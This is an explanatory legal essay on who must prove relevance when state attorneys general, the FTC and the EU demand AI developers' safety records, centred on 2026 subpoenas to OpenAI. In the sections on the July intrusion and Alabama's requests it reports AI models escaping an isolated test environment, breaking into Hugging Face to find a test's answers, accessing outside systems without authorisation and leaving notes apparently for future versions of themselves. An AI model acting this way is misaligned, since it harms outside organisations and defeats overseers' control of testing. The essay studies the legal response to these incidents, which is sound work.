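# Burdens of proof when AI developers are compelled to produce safety documents

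## Safety documents, the demands for them, and what a burden of proof is

A burden of proof is a rule about who must convince a court or regulator of a disputed fact, and therefore who loses if the fact isn't proved. The rule began to matter a great deal to AI developers in 2026, when prosecutors, state attorneys general, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency) and the European Commission (the EU's executive) all sought their safety records. A company ordered to produce records can comply, negotiate a narrower order or fight it. If it fights, the law determines which side must show that the records matter to a lawful inquiry, and which side must show that complying would cost too much or reveal something secret.

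### The records

Safety documentation means a developer's records of how it tests, monitors and limits its models. The large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the steps they will take if they find them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. With a major new model they usually also publish a system card, a report by their research and safety teams on test results and known weaknesses. Authorities can read both without an order. In a dispute these documents serve mostly as promises, because a consumer-protection case often depends on the difference between what a company told the public and what its staff knew.

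The rest stays inside the company. Raw evaluation logs automatically record each prompt in a test, each command the model ran, and each result. They are bulky. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from a single weekend, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A system card may summarize thousands of test runs in a few percentages, which outsiders can check only with the logs. Monitoring records contain the alerts that software or staff raised while a model was working, and any responses to them.

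People write incident reports after something has gone wrong, often with outside help. For the July intrusion, OpenAI (2026) brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and arranged for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems, to assess how the models had behaved, so people outside the company hold part of the record.

Staff warnings have no fixed form and may be emails, chat messages or formal complaints. They can be the hardest records to find and the most damaging. They can also be risky to write. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of the three had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, but the Associated Press later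 reported that the three dispute its account.

### The demands of 2026

Florida acted first. On 21 April 2026, its attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a fatal shooting at Florida State University in 2025 (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). Prosecutors had read the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, and under Florida law a person who aids or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the one who commits it. According to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), prosecutors subpoenaed all policies and internal training materials on users who threaten others or themselves, and on cooperation with the police, from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026, with the date of every change. They also subpoenaed organisation charts,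 a list of the employees working on ChatGPT, and the company's public statements about the shooting. The office's published list includes no test results or logs.

On 12 June New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a much broader subpoena on behalf of a coalition of states. It covered advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, minors and older people, deep learning models, company policies, and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users). *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters had seen the subpoena, for the number of states. The coalition had not announced the investigation, and *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (Méndez and Seetharaman, 2026) relies on one unnamed source. The Associated Press wrote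 to a dozen attorneys general the next day and got no reply (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). OpenAI said it would respond constructively.

After an intrusion by OpenAI's models, the demands shifted from chatbots' effects on their users to models' behaviour during testing. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability and had broken into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype that the company had never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. In the same month Anthropic, a rival developer, said that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

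OpenAI and the states give different accounts of how the intrusion was discovered. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, a group of attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had not known its agent was loose, and that it traced the intrusion to its own products only after Hugging Face had detected it and told the FBI. OpenAI had written that its own security team discovered the anomalous activity internally. Both accounts could be true if the team noticed something odd and learned only later what it was. Timestamps in the monitoring records, which OpenAI holds, would probably settle the matter.

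Alabama, one of the states behind the letter, went further. On 20 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which ordered OpenAI to answer sixteen requests by 14 September. The requests covered the July intrusion, similar incidents, the safeguards around model testing and the concerns that staff had raised about it. This is an administrative subpoena, an order to produce documents that an agency or attorney general issues without a judge's prior approval and that only a court can enforce. Four days later the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) said it would investigate whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer-protection laws.

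The European Commission sent its first requests under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in the same month. Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, but did not name them (The Star, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*). According to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*, it did not write to some providers because it was already in close contact with them, so the August letters may have missed the companies with the best-known incidents. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the breaches and asked whether these had affected organisations in the EU (Bloomberg, *Anthropic, OpenAI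 Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). In early December it was still assessing the replies, and people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings that month or in January.

California served its subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office said the subpoena was part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion and a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models. The announcement describes the subject of the subpoena but does not list the documents demanded. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened safeguards across its research systems (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

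The FTC followed on 14 October by sending OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands (CIDs), which are pre-lawsuit orders for documents, written answers or testimony. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and planned to send demands to third parties later. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* also lists marketing materials, which fits the FTC's usual case that a company misled its customers. In the same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law.

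### Burdens and standards of proof

American lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties that can fall on different parties. The burden of coming forward is the duty to give the court some evidence on an issue. Textbooks mostly call it the burden of production, which is easy to confuse with producing documents. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

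Suppose a state sues a developer and alleges that nobody was monitoring a model during a dangerous test. The state bears both burdens at the start. If it files no evidence, it loses the point at once. If it files testimony from an engineer who says the monitor was off, it has a prima facie case, which is enough evidence to win the point unless the other side answers it. The developer then has to offer evidence of its own, such as an alert that the monitor sent that night. If it does, the judge or jury weighs all the evidence together. The burden of persuasion stays with the state throughout, so the developer never has to prove that the monitor was on. It only has to offer evidence from which a reasonable person could believe that it was.

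The standard of proof, a separate matter, is how convincing the evidence must be. "Some evidence" is the lowest standard in common use. It is met if anything in the record supports the point, and the court does not weigh the other side. The US Supreme Court adopted it in *Superintendent v. Hill* (1985) for prison boards that take away an inmate's credits for good behaviour. Preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary standard in American civil cases, means more likely than not. Clear and convincing evidence must make the point highly probable. Courts reserve it for more serious matters, such as committing a person to a psychiatric hospital against their will (*Addington v. Texas*, 1979).

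Judges use "clear evidence" mainly when someone accuses officials of acting improperly, and they have never settled where it ranks among the other standards. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so Florida would need that to convict OpenAI, but not to obtain a policy manual. EU courts do not use these American standards. In competition cases, for example, they require the Commission to produce sufficiently precise and consistent evidence of an infringement, and they give the company the benefit of the doubt.

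The allocation of the burden decides the case when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose that in the monitoring dispute two engineers remember that the monitor was off, two others, equally credible, remember that it was on, and the judge puts the chance that it was off at exactly 50 per cent. If the state must prove by a preponderance that the monitor was off, it needs more than 50 per cent, so it loses. If a statute instead makes the developer prove by a preponderance that the monitor was on, the developer loses on the same testimony. If a fifth witness moves the judge to 55 per cent for "off", the state wins under either rule.

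So under the ordinary civil standard, who bears the burden of proof decides a case only when the evidence is evenly balanced. The US Labor Department used to award benefits to sick coal miners in such cases. In *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court held that federal administrative law did not allow this, because the person asking for an order has to persuade. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the Court remarked that very few cases end in exact balance, so the allocation of the burden may rarely decide a case under this standard.

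Who bears the burden of proof matters more when the standard rises. Courts attach no official figure to clear and convincing evidence, but 75 per cent can serve as an illustration. A state that must prove "off" to that standard loses if the judge puts the probability of "off" at 75 per cent or below. A developer that must prove "on" to the same standard loses if the judge puts the probability of "off" at 25 per cent or above. Across half the scale, from 25 to 75 per cent, whichever side bears the burden therefore loses. The burden also matters more when one side holds all the evidence, because an outsider who bears it may be unable to raise the judge's estimate even to 50 per cent.

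### Producing a document, using it, and breaking the law

News reports on the 2026 demands can conflate three questions: whether a developer must hand over a document, whether anyone may use it as evidence, and whether the developer broke the law. Each question has its own burden and standard. An internal report on the July intrusion, with a list of the fixes OpenAI made afterwards, can illustrate all three.

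Whether OpenAI must give Alabama the report depends first on whether it is reasonably relevant, a low standard that is met if the material may bear on a lawful investigation. Alabama does not have to show that OpenAI did anything wrong, since the investigation is meant to find that out. OpenAI can still object, for instance by arguing that lawyers prepared the report for expected litigation.

A court would decide whether Alabama may use the report only if the state offered it as evidence in a case. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states follow in some form, a party may not use later safety improvements to prove negligence or other culpable conduct. The rule is meant to keep companies from hesitating to fix things. A state might therefore obtain the list of fixes but be unable to cite it to a jury as proof of carelessness. If OpenAI disputed that stronger controls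 had been feasible, the state could offer the list as evidence on that point. A state can generally use a company's own statements against it, but the company needs an exception to the hearsay rule (the bar on proving a fact by an out-of-court statement) to use the same report in its own favour. EU courts have no comparable set of exclusions and mostly consider how reliable a piece of evidence is.

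Whether OpenAI broke the law would be decided at the end of a case, and a state seeking civil penalties ordinarily has to prove a violation by a preponderance of the evidence. Tom's Hardware noted in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* that California's subpoena does not mean investigators have found any violation. Attorneys general can blur the distinction between investigating a violation and proving one. The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced its subpoena as part of an investigation into the company's "complete lack of oversight", which it would have to prove. Ashley Taylor, a lawyer at Troutman Pepper Locke, said in remarks collected in the firm's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack* that Alabama would probably share the responses with other states while it assessed whether any of the material could support a legal claim.

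The two questions can have different answers. OpenAI might hand over every record that Alabama asked for and still win the lawsuit, or it might persuade a court to narrow the subpoena and still lose on evidence from Hugging Face, which has its own record of that weekend.

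## What an authority must show to prove relevance

Alabama cannot punish OpenAI for ignoring its subpoena, which has no contempt clause and states no penalty, as The Next Web noted in *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. If the company holds records back, the state has to ask a judge for an order, and only then does it have to prove anything. In mid-September, two days after the deadline, Katherine Robertson, the attorney general's chief counsel, who signed the subpoena, said the state had been in contact with OpenAI but had not received everything it sought (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*).

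### What a federal judge checks

Federal courts have the most developed test, and state courts borrow heavily from it. The agency must show that Congress gave it the power to issue this kind of subpoena and that it followed the required steps, such as setting a return date and serving the right person. It must also show that the material could be relevant to an investigation it may lawfully conduct. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explained that the agency bears the initial burden on all three points in *QueerDoc, PLLC v. USDOJ* (2026), a dispute over the Justice Department's subpoena to an online clinic.

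An agency normally meets that burden with an affidavit, a sworn written statement from the official running the investigation. It states that the agency is looking into a certain kind of violation, that it followed its rules and that the records may help. Once the agency has made this prima facie case, the recipient has to persuade the judge that something is wrong with the demand, and has few defences left.

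Courts take the agency's word that the documents it wants are relevant. Judges reason that investigations would stall if every subpoena led to a small trial, and that an agency can't be expected to prove a violation before it has looked for one. Relevance also depends on what the agency is investigating, which the agency itself decides, so its own official is the obvious witness on the point and the recipient can rarely contradict him.

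An agency can weaken the relevance test by describing its investigation broadly, which makes more documents relevant. Courts therefore require the description to be somewhat specific. In *CFPB v. ACICS* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that an agency may define its inquiry quite generally, but refused to enforce a demand from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that described its subject only as unlawful acts in connection with accrediting for-profit colleges. The Ninth Circuit distinguished the clinic's case from *Peters v. United States* (1988), where it had refused to enforce a subpoena that named neither the suspected violations nor the people under investigation. Alabama named OpenAI, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a particular incident. That is probably enough, although the state did not identify which of the Act's prohibited practices it meant.

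The agency must show that the material it demands is "reasonably relevant." Judges also use a second formula, which can sound like a different test but sets how closely they examine the agency's own view of relevance. Under it, a judge must enforce the demand unless the material is "plainly incompetent or irrelevant to any lawful purpose" of the agency. ("Incompetent" is an old legal term for evidence that a court could not admit.) The judge therefore overrides the agency's initial assessment only in an extreme case, and a document that might or might not matter goes to the agency.

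### How the standard became so low

The US Supreme Court at first applied a stricter rule. In *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924), it refused to enforce an FTC order that tobacco companies hand over a year of correspondence with their customers. Justice Holmes wrote that "a ground must be laid" and that the ground and the demand must both be reasonable. The agency had to offer some evidence that the papers it wanted would matter.

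The low standard for relevance comes from *Endicott Johnson Corp. v. Perkins* (1943). Endicott Johnson sold footwear to the US government in the 1930s under contracts that fixed minimum wages and overtime pay. The Secretary of Labor suspected that it had underpaid workers at plants the contracts didn't name, including tanneries and a carton department, and she subpoenaed their payrolls. The company handed over the records of the named plants but refused the rest, because it thought the law did not cover the other workers. The trial judge decided to settle that question first, and ruled for the company. The Supreme Court held that he had no authority to settle it before enforcing the subpoena. The payrolls were not plainly irrelevant to the Secretary's work, so he had to order the company to produce them. Justice Murphy dissented. He warned that well-meaning but over-zealous officials with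 uncontrolled subpoena power could become oppressive, and he thought Congress had sent such disputes to judges so that they would do more than sign the order.

The statute in *Endicott Johnson* was unusual because it made the Secretary's own factual findings conclusive for the award of government contracts, so a judge who made those findings first would have been taking over her job. An attorney general has no comparable power to decide cases. But in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), a dispute over subpoenas to newspaper publishers, the Court applied the same approach to a general wage law. It held that the labour official could enforce a subpoena before any court had ruled that the law covered the business.

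*United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950) supplied the modern wording of the relevance test. The FTC had obtained a court order against a group of salt producers over their pricing, and in 1947 it told them to file detailed reports showing that they were still obeying it. Two companies refused, arguing that the FTC had accused them of nothing new and was on a fishing expedition. The Supreme Court assumed they were right about this and enforced the demand for reports anyway. Justice Jackson compared the agency to a grand jury, which may investigate on suspicion or simply to assure itself that nobody has broken the law. Even "official curiosity", he wrote, would be reason enough. It was sufficient that the inquiry was within the agency's authority, the demand was not too indefinite and the information was reasonably relevant.

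Jackson, citing *American Tobacco*, accepted that an investigation could be so sweeping, and so unrelated to its proper subject, that it exceeded the agency's power. He also set a condition that matters more in practice. A company that thinks an order excessive should first ask the agency to narrow it and offer evidence of what compliance would cost. The salt companies did neither, arguing instead that the FTC could not issue such an order at all, and so lost the chance to contest its size. If OpenAI ever has to fight Alabama's subpoena in court, its letters to Robertson's office about particular requests may help it more than any general argument about state power.

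In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the Supreme Court set out four things the Internal Revenue Service must show to enforce a demand for records. The agency wanted to re-examine a laundry company's records for years it had already examined, and the company's president refused unless it first showed grounds for suspecting fraud. The Court held that the agency did not need probable cause, but had to show that the investigation had a legitimate purpose, that the inquiry might be relevant to that purpose, that it did not already have the information, and that it had followed the required administrative steps. The Court added that a recipient may defeat a demand by proving an improper purpose, such as harassment. Later courts applied the four requirements well beyond tax.

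*Morton Salt* did not include the factor about information the agency already has, but that factor could come up in the OpenAI investigations. OpenAI told CNN that it would give the relevant authorities a technical report once it had finished its review, according to *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*, a CNN story carried by Scripps News. That technical report would not satisfy Alabama's subpoena, because it would be a summary, and the state wants to check OpenAI's account against the underlying files. The factor would carry more weight if another state gave Alabama the same files.

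In *McLane Co. v. EEOC* (2017), the Supreme Court held that an appeals court should defer to a trial judge's ruling on whether the information an agency demands is relevant, and reverse it only for an abuse of discretion, because relevance depends heavily on the facts of each dispute. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, was investigating a woman's complaint that McLane, a grocery distributor, had dismissed her after she failed a strength test on her return from maternity leave. McLane gave the agency information about other people who took the test, but withheld their names and contact details. The trial judge thought the agency did not need the names at that stage, but an appeals court considered the question afresh and disagreed.

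When the case went back to the appeals court, the agency still won. The court held that the trial judge had wrongly required the agency to show that the information was necessary, when it only had to show that it was relevant. So a developer that loses before the trial judge has little hope on appeal, and one that wins can still lose there if the judge required more than relevance.

### Whether consumer law reaches a private test

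The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) set out the state's theory that OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" may have violated consumer-protection law. OpenAI could argue in response to Alabama's subpoena that the July test had nothing to do with consumers, because it was testing its own models for its own purposes and no Alabamian bought anything. The victim of the break-in was a company, while the Act protects people who buy goods or services for personal, family or household use. The Next Web noted that none of the sixteen requests mentions Alabama's consumers or conduct directed at the state.

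Alabama's best argument for relevance concerns what OpenAI told its customers. The Act prohibits specific misleading practices and any other unconscionable, false, misleading or deceptive practice in trade. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to Alabamians and publishes documents about how it tests its models. If staff knew that the controls didn't work as described, internal test records would be evidence of whether those public statements were misleading. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* (theinnovationattorney, 2026) notes that statutes of this kind generally don't require an attorney general to prove that a particular consumer was harmed. The broader theory, that careless testing is itself a consumer violation, looks much weaker because it is hard to say who was deceived.

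A judge would probably not choose between these arguments when deciding whether to enforce the subpoena. Courts usually treat a coverage objection, which claims that the law doesn't apply to the conduct, as premature. OpenAI would be in much the same position as Endicott Johnson if it offered its files on ChatGPT but withheld those on its laboratory tests. The clinic in *QueerDoc* similarly argued that its web pages were not drug "labeling" and that federal drug law did not regulate prescribing. The majority answered that these were defences to a lawsuit the government might never bring.

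An exception applies when the agency has no jurisdiction over the subject at all, but the recipient has to show this without disputing the facts. In *EEOC v. Karuk Tribe Housing Authority* (2001), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce a subpoena because, as a matter of law, the age-discrimination statute did not apply to a tribe's dispute with one of its own members. OpenAI would need a similar, purely legal argument, for example that the Alabama Act never reaches conduct outside a sale. That would be difficult because Alabama's theory depends on what the company promised, whether the tested models were also in products on sale, and what its engineers knew, all of which the state would be using the subpoena to find out.

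This rule means a developer may have to hand over internal records under a statute that turns out not to apply, and if the state never sues, no court will ever say so. The justification is that companies could otherwise halt any inquiry by raising a legal question that depends on the records they are withholding. That is a good reason when the records are payrolls and the law plainly covers some of the workers, but it is less convincing when the connection to the statute is weak and the demand includes most of a company's safety work. Even then, the developer's remedy is to get the demand narrowed, since a judge is unlikely to rule first on whether the statute applies.

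A Florida court may be the first to rule on whether a state deceptive-practices act covers model development. Florida sued OpenAI in June under its act, among other claims, and later asked the judge to stop the company from developing models without independent approval. Its motion cites the Hugging Face intrusion. The Tom's Hardware article *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* expresses doubt that such an order would have force outside the state. A decision that Florida's act does not cover model development would not bind an Alabama judge, but it would help OpenAI argue that Alabama's inquiry had no lawful subject.

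### The tests in New York, California and Alabama

New York, which served the subpoena for the 42-state coalition, requires slightly more than *Morton Salt* does. In *Myerson v. Lentini Bros.* (1973), a dispute between New York City's consumer affairs commissioner and a moving company, the state's highest court held that an agency needs authority, relevance and some basis for its inquiry. An agency cannot search through a business merely because violations might turn up, so official curiosity alone would not be enough.

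The court's later decision in *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988), which concerned antitrust subpoenas to brewers, left that extra requirement with little practical effect. The court presumed that the attorney general was acting in good faith and required only a reasonable relation between the materials and the subject of the investigation. It held that judges should quash a subpoena only if the search is obviously futile or the material is utterly irrelevant to any proper inquiry. A company that objects must ask the attorney general to withdraw or modify the subpoena before going to court.

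New York could find a factual basis for the coalition's request about sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which endorsed harmful and delusional statements by users. The company withdrew the update four days after releasing it. Theinnovationattorney recounts that OpenAI traced the problem to a training signal based on users' approval. Other parts of the June subpoena, such as those about advertising to older people, would need their own factual basis.

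California's Supreme Court adopted the federal *Morton Salt* formula almost word for word in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), along with the comparison to a grand jury. When a company refuses a subpoena, the state petitions a trial court, which must order compliance if it finds that the department head properly issued the subpoena. California also has an advantage over Alabama because OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco.

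The Alabama Code's *Discovery of Information* (2023), section 8-19-9, allows the attorney general to subpoena "relevant papers, documents, and physical evidence" to help with any inquiry into "possible violations" of the Act. *Discovery of Information* (2026) keeps the same wording. A possible violation is a very low threshold. Before suing for an injunction, by contrast, the attorney general needs "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law, is breaking it or is about to do so, according to the Alabama Code's *Restraining orders* (2006).

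OpenAI might argue that nobody in Alabama had complained, citing another section, in the Code of Alabama's *Enforcement* (2023), which describes preliminary investigations as a way to judge the merit of complaints. That argument is weak because section 8-19-9 covers any inquiry. Under the Act, courts should take guidance from interpretations of federal law on the FTC, so an Alabama judge would probably borrow the *Morton Salt* test, which came from an FTC case.

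The paragraph lets the attorney general apply to a court when a person fails to obey "without lawful excuse", but it does not settle who has to prove an excuse. Ordinarily, the state would have to show that it issued a proper subpoena and that the company did not comply, and the company would have to prove its excuse. It is also unclear what counts as proper service. The state must follow "the appropriate" Alabama rules of civil procedure, and its lawyers sent the subpoena by certified mail to OpenAI's general counsel in San Francisco. An objection to the method of service would be worth raising, but it would at best cause a delay, because the state could serve the subpoena again.

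### Enforcing a subpoena in another state

Alabama's larger problem is that its courts have no general power over companies based elsewhere. The state has to apply to "a court of competent jurisdiction", and it could start with one of its own. An Alabama judge would ask whether OpenAI has enough dealings with the state and whether the dispute arises from or relates to them. OpenAI has customers in Alabama, which helps the state, but the July test took place elsewhere. The gap between the test and consumers is a weak objection to coverage, but it could help OpenAI more here because judges decide jurisdiction at the outset.

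New Jersey's Supreme Court interpreted regulators' subpoena power broadly in *Silverman v. Berkson* (1995), allowing the state to subpoena a non-resident who had taken part in its securities market. An Alabama judge who agreed could order OpenAI to comply and hold it in contempt if it refused, but Alabama might need a California court's help to enforce the order against the company in California.

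Most states, including California, have a simplified procedure for outside subpoenas: a party takes one to a local court clerk, who issues a matching local subpoena. The procedure covers subpoenas issued under a court's authority, but Alabama's attorney general issued this one before any lawsuit was filed. The state could first obtain an order from an Alabama judge, or ask a California court to help as a courtesy between states. It could also sue OpenAI in Alabama. If the court accepted jurisdiction, OpenAI, as a party, would have to answer document requests wherever it kept its files. To sue, Alabama would need "reason to believe", and it would take on the burden of proving a violation. Getting the records from California might be easier.

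OpenAI does not have to go to court before the authority does. In *Google v. Hood* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Google had sued too early when it tried to block a subpoena from Mississippi's attorney general. The state had not gone to court to enforce the subpoena, and Google faced no penalty until a judge ordered it to comply. Companies that allege retaliation for speech have sometimes got into federal court sooner. A company with an ordinary relevance objection usually negotiates, puts its objections in writing and waits to see whether the authority goes to court.

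### Demands from the FTC and Congress

The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic come under a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 57b-1. The agency may issue a civil investigative demand (CID) when it has reason to believe that someone holds material relevant to a possible violation, and the CID must state the conduct under investigation and the law that applies. Courts judge relevance against the commissioners' resolution authorising the investigation, so a developer should obtain that resolution first. A recipient that objects must petition the Commission, ordinarily within twenty days, before raising the objection in court. Like Alabama, the FTC needs a court order to compel compliance.

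Relevance to a congressional committee depends on whether the material could inform legislation, since the committee is not investigating a violation. *Congressional Subpoenas* (Armstrong, Hariharan et al., 2026) lists the requirements: proper authorisation under the committee's rules, a clear description of what it wants, reasonable time to comply, a valid legislative purpose, and a demand no broader than that purpose reasonably needs. These requirements are formally stricter than *Morton Salt*, but a recipient often cannot raise them as defences before a judge until the House or Senate has voted to hold it in contempt. Wilful refusal is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so the risk of prosecution depends partly on which party holds the White House. A chamber can instead vote to bring a civil suit.

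### Three of Alabama's sixteen requests

Half of the requests (1 to 7 and 10) concern the July intrusion and the test that led to it: who took part, which systems the models reached, how OpenAI found out, what safeguards it had and what damage followed. Requests 11, 12, 13 and 15 concern other episodes, including any in which models used exposed credentials or left notes apparently meant for future versions of themselves. Requests 8, 9, 14 and 16 concern OpenAI's testing more generally and the warnings its staff gave. Request 7, for everything about the unreleased model, and Request 14, for everything about evaluation policies, raise harder questions about secrecy and cost than about relevance.

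Much of the breadth comes from the phrase "relating to". The Alabama Attorney General defined it to cover anything "relevant in any way to the subject matter in question", as well as anything that refers to the subject, comments on it, gives its background or served as the basis for a decision about it. The subject matter here is the incident, not a possible violation of the Act. If two engineers cancelled a lunch because of the intrusion, their messages would relate to it, but they wouldn't help decide whether OpenAI deceived its customers.

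The state also used the phrase in its definition of the intrusion, which covers events "relating to" any events described on two web pages, one by OpenAI and one by Hugging Face, and any other unauthorised access by an OpenAI model in July. A judge need not throw out a subpoena for loose drafting. In *Morton Salt*, the companies feared that the order would make them ship extensive files to Washington, but the Court doubted that it should read the order that way. An Alabama judge could likewise enforce the requests on a narrower reading.

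In request 2, Alabama demands all documents relating to the July intrusion or to the model testing that led to it. Its best argument is that these events are the subject of the investigation. OpenAI has admitted that the intrusion happened, so the state already has a stronger basis for its demand than the FTC had against the tobacco companies. The state also cannot know in advance which files show what the company knew about its safeguards. OpenAI's best argument is that "all documents" is too broad, especially when applied to the testing. The testing may have produced an enormous number of logs, and most entries would show only that a model ran a command. Drafts and annotated copies count as separate documents, which adds to the total.

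Alabama should win on relevance. The command logs may be among the most useful records, because they could show when an alert should have gone off. OpenAI's objection is really about volume, and the company could offer a sample of the logs, or those from the days around the intrusion, while handing over the incident reports and internal messages in full. If Alabama refused a sensible offer like this, a judge might well impose it.

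In request 8, Alabama orders OpenAI to name every employee, officer and agent who has voiced a concern about how safe or secure a model test was. The request has no time limit and no link to July. The state's best precedent is *McLane*, where the agency obtained workers' names because it might want to interview them. Staff warnings bear directly on what OpenAI knew, and the Alabama Act imposes civil penalties only for knowing violations. The letter that Alabama and other states sent in August also told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers. The Next Web reads the two documents together as suggesting that the states want to find these employees to protect them as well as to question them.

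OpenAI could answer that raising concerns about tests is the daily work of its safety staff. An engineer who asks in a code review whether a test environment can reach the internet has raised a concern about security, and so has a researcher who complained years ago that a now-retired model was tested too hastily. Read literally, the request could produce a list of nearly everyone who has worked on safety at the company, and Alabama would learn very little about July from it. In *McLane*, by contrast, everyone named had taken the same test, and that test was the subject of the complaint.

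Apart from relevance, OpenAI can object that some of the requests demand written answers, which section 8-19-9 does not expressly authorise. The section authorises subpoenas to appear and produce papers, documents and physical evidence, and it allows the attorney general to put people under oath. Congress expressly gave the FTC power to demand written answers, which is why the FTC could order reports in *Morton Salt*. If nobody at OpenAI has compiled a list of people who raised concerns, request 8 is an order to write a new document. Requests 1, 3 and 5 also call for names or descriptions and have the same weakness.

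Alabama could reply that it may summon a company representative to testify, and that a written list is a cheaper way to get the same information. A judge might accept that, but the state would be safer demanding existing complaints and the names on them. Request 9 doesn't do this as drafted, because it covers only complaints by people OpenAI has identified in response to request 8.

Request 8 is therefore the most vulnerable of the three. The state's interest in warnings about the July test, or about similar tests of hacking ability, is strong enough to survive almost any relevance objection. Its interest in every concern about every test is hard to distinguish from general curiosity, which is enough under *Morton Salt* but not under *Myerson*. A likely compromise would limit the request to tests of hacking ability over the previous year or two and let OpenAI withhold names until Alabama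 had read the complaints.

Request 12 covers all documents on any other incident in which an OpenAI model or agent gained unauthorised access to a computer, account, network or service, again with no time limit. The argument for relevance is straightforward. OpenAI may have been unlucky or underestimated its models if the July intrusion was the first of its kind, but similar earlier incidents would have given it notice and would change how its public statements about safety are read. Later incidents may also show whether the repairs it announced were effective. Tom's Hardware mentions one incident that would plainly fall within the request, unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal.

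The same report refers to tens of thousands of incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating between them. The subpoena does not define "unauthorized", and it does not distinguish a model that breaks into another company from a customer's coding agent that opens a folder it was told to leave alone. It also requires OpenAI to supplement its answers as new documents appear, so the work would have no fixed end. OpenAI could argue that this is the kind of sweeping demand Jackson had in mind when he kept an outer limit in *Morton Salt*. The argument is stronger for trivial incidents than for serious ones. The whole category is too close to the subject of Alabama's investigation for a judge to call it plainly irrelevant, so OpenAI would do better to propose a start date and a threshold, such as access to a system belonging to someone outside the company and its customers.

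## The presumption of regularity and the evidence that rebuts it

Even if a court finds Alabama's requests relevant, OpenAI can try to have them narrowed. To defeat the whole subpoena, it would probably have to challenge the state's motives. It would start at a disadvantage because, under the presumption of regularity, American courts assume that officials act properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise.

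### What courts presume

The usual wording of the presumption comes from *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926). During the First World War the US government seized German-owned chemical patents and then sold them cheaply to a foundation that served American manufacturers. A later administration sued to undo the sales, arguing among other things that the official who authorised them had not known the important facts. The Supreme Court presumed that he had known them, because nobody had offered clear evidence that he neglected his duty, and the government lost. Today the presumption usually helps the government.

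In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway through a Memphis park without explaining why no other route would do. The Supreme Court applied the presumption of regularity to his decision but held that it did not shield the decision from "a thorough, probing, in-depth review". It sent the case back so that a judge could examine the papers the Secretary had relied on.

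*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) was much less helpful to people who suspect officials of bad motives. Black defendants facing crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles said prosecutors had picked them because of their race, and they asked for the prosecutors' files. The Court held that they first had to produce some evidence that prosecutors had spared people of other races who could have faced the same charges. They had not, so they did not get the files. A company that suspects a regulator's motives has the same difficulty, since the regulator holds most of the proof.

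Even with the presumption, an agency must make a prima facie case, usually by affidavit, before a court will enforce its subpoena. The presumption covers what an affidavit can't easily prove, such as whether the official who signed it is sincere. If the agency has no power over the subject, a court won't enforce the subpoena even if the agency's motives are good.

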